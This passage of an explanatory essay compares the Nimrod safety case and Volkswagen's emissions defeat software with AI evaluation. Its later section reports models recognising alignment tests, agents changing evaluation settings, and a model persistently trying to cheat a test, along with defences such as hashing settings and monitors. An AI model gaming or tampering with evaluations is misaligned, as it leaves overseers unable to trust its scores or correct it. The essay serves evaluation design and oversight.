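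Software could have helped more with the leaks, but the programmer would first have had to find out whether the estimate of one leak per million hours was for the whole aircraft or for a single coupling. Suppose the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year. If the estimate was for the whole aircraft, the fleet should have had one leak a century, and the recorded rate of one a fortnight, or 26 a year, was 2,600 times that. If it was for one coupling, and each aircraft had 100, the fleet should have had one leak a year, so the records would still contradict the estimate, but by a factor of 26.

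Supporters of coded safety cases can fairly reply that the documents that failed here were prose. The people responsible didn't properly read the reports that gave the number of open hazards, and a coded version would at least have exposed the omission. This is a good reason to keep the hazard list as data and compare it with equipment lists and maintenance records. It is a weaker reason to code the rest of the safety case, because someone who approves a report without reading it might approve a screen of green ticks just as readily. Haddon-Cave also warns that people take false comfort from complicated GSN diagrams. Part of the Nimrod's safety case was already on a computer, but the only terminal with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site.

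### Software that recognised the test

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a car in the United States. The application must include the results of a standard laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. According to the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, the application must also describe and justify every device that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emissions controls in response. The EPA doesn't certify cars with a "defeat device", meaning a device of this kind that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine.

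In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market. They realised that they couldn't meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides with a car that enough people would want to buy, so they wrote software to cheat the test. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* explains how it worked. In outline:

```
if the car's speed follows a published test cycle:
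    run the emissions controls fully
else:
    run them at a reduced level
```

In the second mode, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. In 2014 the engineers made the software better at recognizing tests by having it check the angle of the steering wheel, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered. They installed the new version in existing cars as an update, which the company told regulators and customers was meant to improve durability and emissions.

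The fraud began to emerge when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on real roads. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable equipment in three cars and drove them on motorways, in cities and up and down hills in California. Two of the cars were also given the standard test in a state laboratory. The limit was about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

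| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | No test in this laboratory | Within the limit, except for about 10 times the limit on the hilly route |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The road tests should if anything have produced lower readings, because they started with a warm engine and emissions are usually highest when the engine is cold. The team had also scanned all three cars for fault codes beforehand and found none, so the cars had passed another automatic check. The study doesn't name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

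The team also drove car B for nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. But on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, its emissions were within the limit. If the researchers had tested it only on a level motorway, they might have concluded that it was clean.

The measurements alone didn't prove fraud. Car C also went far over the limit on hills, and Thompson and colleagues caution against generalising from three cars. Regulators in California and at the EPA spent the next 18 months testing cars and asking Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions, while its employees blamed technical faults. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification tests.

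### Why the laboratory records looked right

An imaginary car that emits 0.022 g/km everywhere would have the same laboratory record as car A. A program that reads only those records has to give the same answer for both cars, however carefully it is written.

By Good's measure from the drone case, a pass in the laboratory is no evidence about a car's emissions on the road. If a car either meets the limits on the road or has Volkswagen's software, it is practically certain to pass in both cases, so the measure is log(1/1) = 0. It would still be 0 after 100 passes. Digital signatures and hardware attestation wouldn't help either, because nobody had altered the results.

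Volkswagen's applications to the EPA were false because they left out the cheating software. The regulators issued the certificates based on what Volkswagen told them. Writing the applications in machine-readable form would not have exposed the omission, because an undeclared device leaves no blank field for a check to find. Comparing the declared devices with the car's program code might have exposed the fraud.

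Driving the cars on ordinary roads exposed the difference in emissions because the software detected a test by its published pattern of speeds. Real traffic doesn't follow that pattern, so the software switched to its other mode, and the researchers could measure the difference without knowing that the software existed.

### Recognition and tampering in AI tests

AI developers have a similar problem, because they use tests to predict how a model will behave outside them, and the model may be able to tell when it is being tested. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

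That figure makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence, because a model that suspected a test may have behaved well for that reason, and the result alone can't rule this out. It doesn't show that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, since a model that suspects a test may still do exactly what it would have done anyway. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the two modes into the car's software, so investigators could at least look for the lines of code that switched between them. A model can learn to tell a test from ordinary use without anyone writing such lines, so there may be nothing comparable to find.

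Interfering with a test is a separate problem. Volkswagen's cars did not tamper with the laboratory's instruments, so the readings were accurate for the car as it ran that day. If an agent can change how an evaluation works, the score may not accurately reflect even what the agent did during the test. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents changed the settings of an evaluation, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). AISI describes a model that tried so persistently to cheat on an accidentally unsolvable test that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

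Tampering is the easier of the two for software to detect. An evaluator can hash the settings and the scoring code, store the hash where the agent can't reach it, and compare it with a new hash after the run. The comparison will show any change, provided the hash covers everything that affects the score. It would not detect a model that recognised the test and left the settings alone. Other kinds of cheating are harder to detect reliably. AISI uses a monitor to look for them, and treats the number of attempts it finds as a minimum because the monitor may miss some.

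### Matching the remedy to the fault

Independent measurement is the best remedy for a record that is accurate but unrepresentative. The university's researchers had no stake in selling the cars, and they tested them on ordinary roads. The American government's 2017 settlement with Volkswagen required the company to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment. This moved testing out of the laboratory but left the manufacturer doing the measuring, although the company also had to accept an outside monitor for at least three years. On the Nimrod, somebody could have opened the compartment and looked for the fire suppression system.

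Testing an AI model in real use is harder than road-testing a car. A diesel car emits nitrogen oxides on every journey, so a few days of driving were enough to measure them. The behaviour that worries AI developers most may be extremely rare. If a model did something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, an evaluator would need to examine about 300,000 ordinary conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Measurement in real use therefore works well for checking common failures, such as invented answers, but not for ruling out rare disasters. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats monitoring during use as one part of oversight, alongside audits before release and investigations after incidents.

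Tests for a system that recognises tests have to look like ordinary use, and making them unannounced isn't enough. An inspector who arrived at Volkswagen without warning and ran the standard cycle would have recorded another pass, because the software recognised the test by its pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations designed to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. An AI evaluator can similarly build tests from real tasks and keep them unpublished. This probably helps, but a model that classifies nearly every case as a likely test may classify these the same way, so the evaluator should report how often it did so along with the score.

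Neither kind of test would have corrected the rating of H73, a bad judgement that nobody challenged. To catch such errors, a safety case needs reviewers whose job is to find defeaters. The Military Aviation Authority points out that writing a safety case and criticising one take different skills, and that organisations often neglect the second. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that their writers would start from what could go wrong instead of assuming that the aircraft was safe. He also wanted the people who fly and maintain an aircraft to have a major role in writing them. Mechanics who dealt with a fuel leak every fortnight would surely have objected to the estimate of "once in a million flying hours".

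Hiring an outside reviewer is not enough. The ministry had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which could approve the work without reading it and expect no consequences. A client could change this by planting a few false statements in the draft, as the bank in the AI Act example planted errors among its loan recommendations, and paying the full fee only if the reviewer finds most of them. Paying for each defeater would be riskier, because it rewards long lists of trivial doubts. The outside experts who now review safety cases for frontier models may also face no consequences for careless approval. A developer that chooses and pays its own reviewers should expect readers to ask what those reviewers would have lost by approving the case.

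Incident reports can correct a judgement that looked reasonable when somebody made it. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave says should have been a "wake up call". Software is well suited to making sure that such a report reaches the safety case:

```
when an incident report names a component:
    for each hazard linked to that component:
        set status to "open"
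        require a new assessment from outside the project team
```

If H73 had been linked to the duct, the rupture would have reopened the hazard. The last line matters because a team that thought the aircraft was "safe anyway" might well have closed the hazard again the same day. Officials running Robodebt also carried on despite warnings. The rule depends on people filing reports and naming the right component, and it can't reopen a hazard that nobody has listed, such as fuel running back from the overflow valve.

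A regulator could apply the same rule to certificates. After the road measurements in 2014, regulators had to keep asking questions, and Volkswagen gained time with each misleading answer. If a large gap between laboratory and road results had automatically suspended new certificates until the company explained it, Volkswagen would have lost sales by delaying. Some honest manufacturers would also have lost sales while they looked for a genuine fault, so the regulator would need to set the threshold carefully and repeat the measurement before acting.
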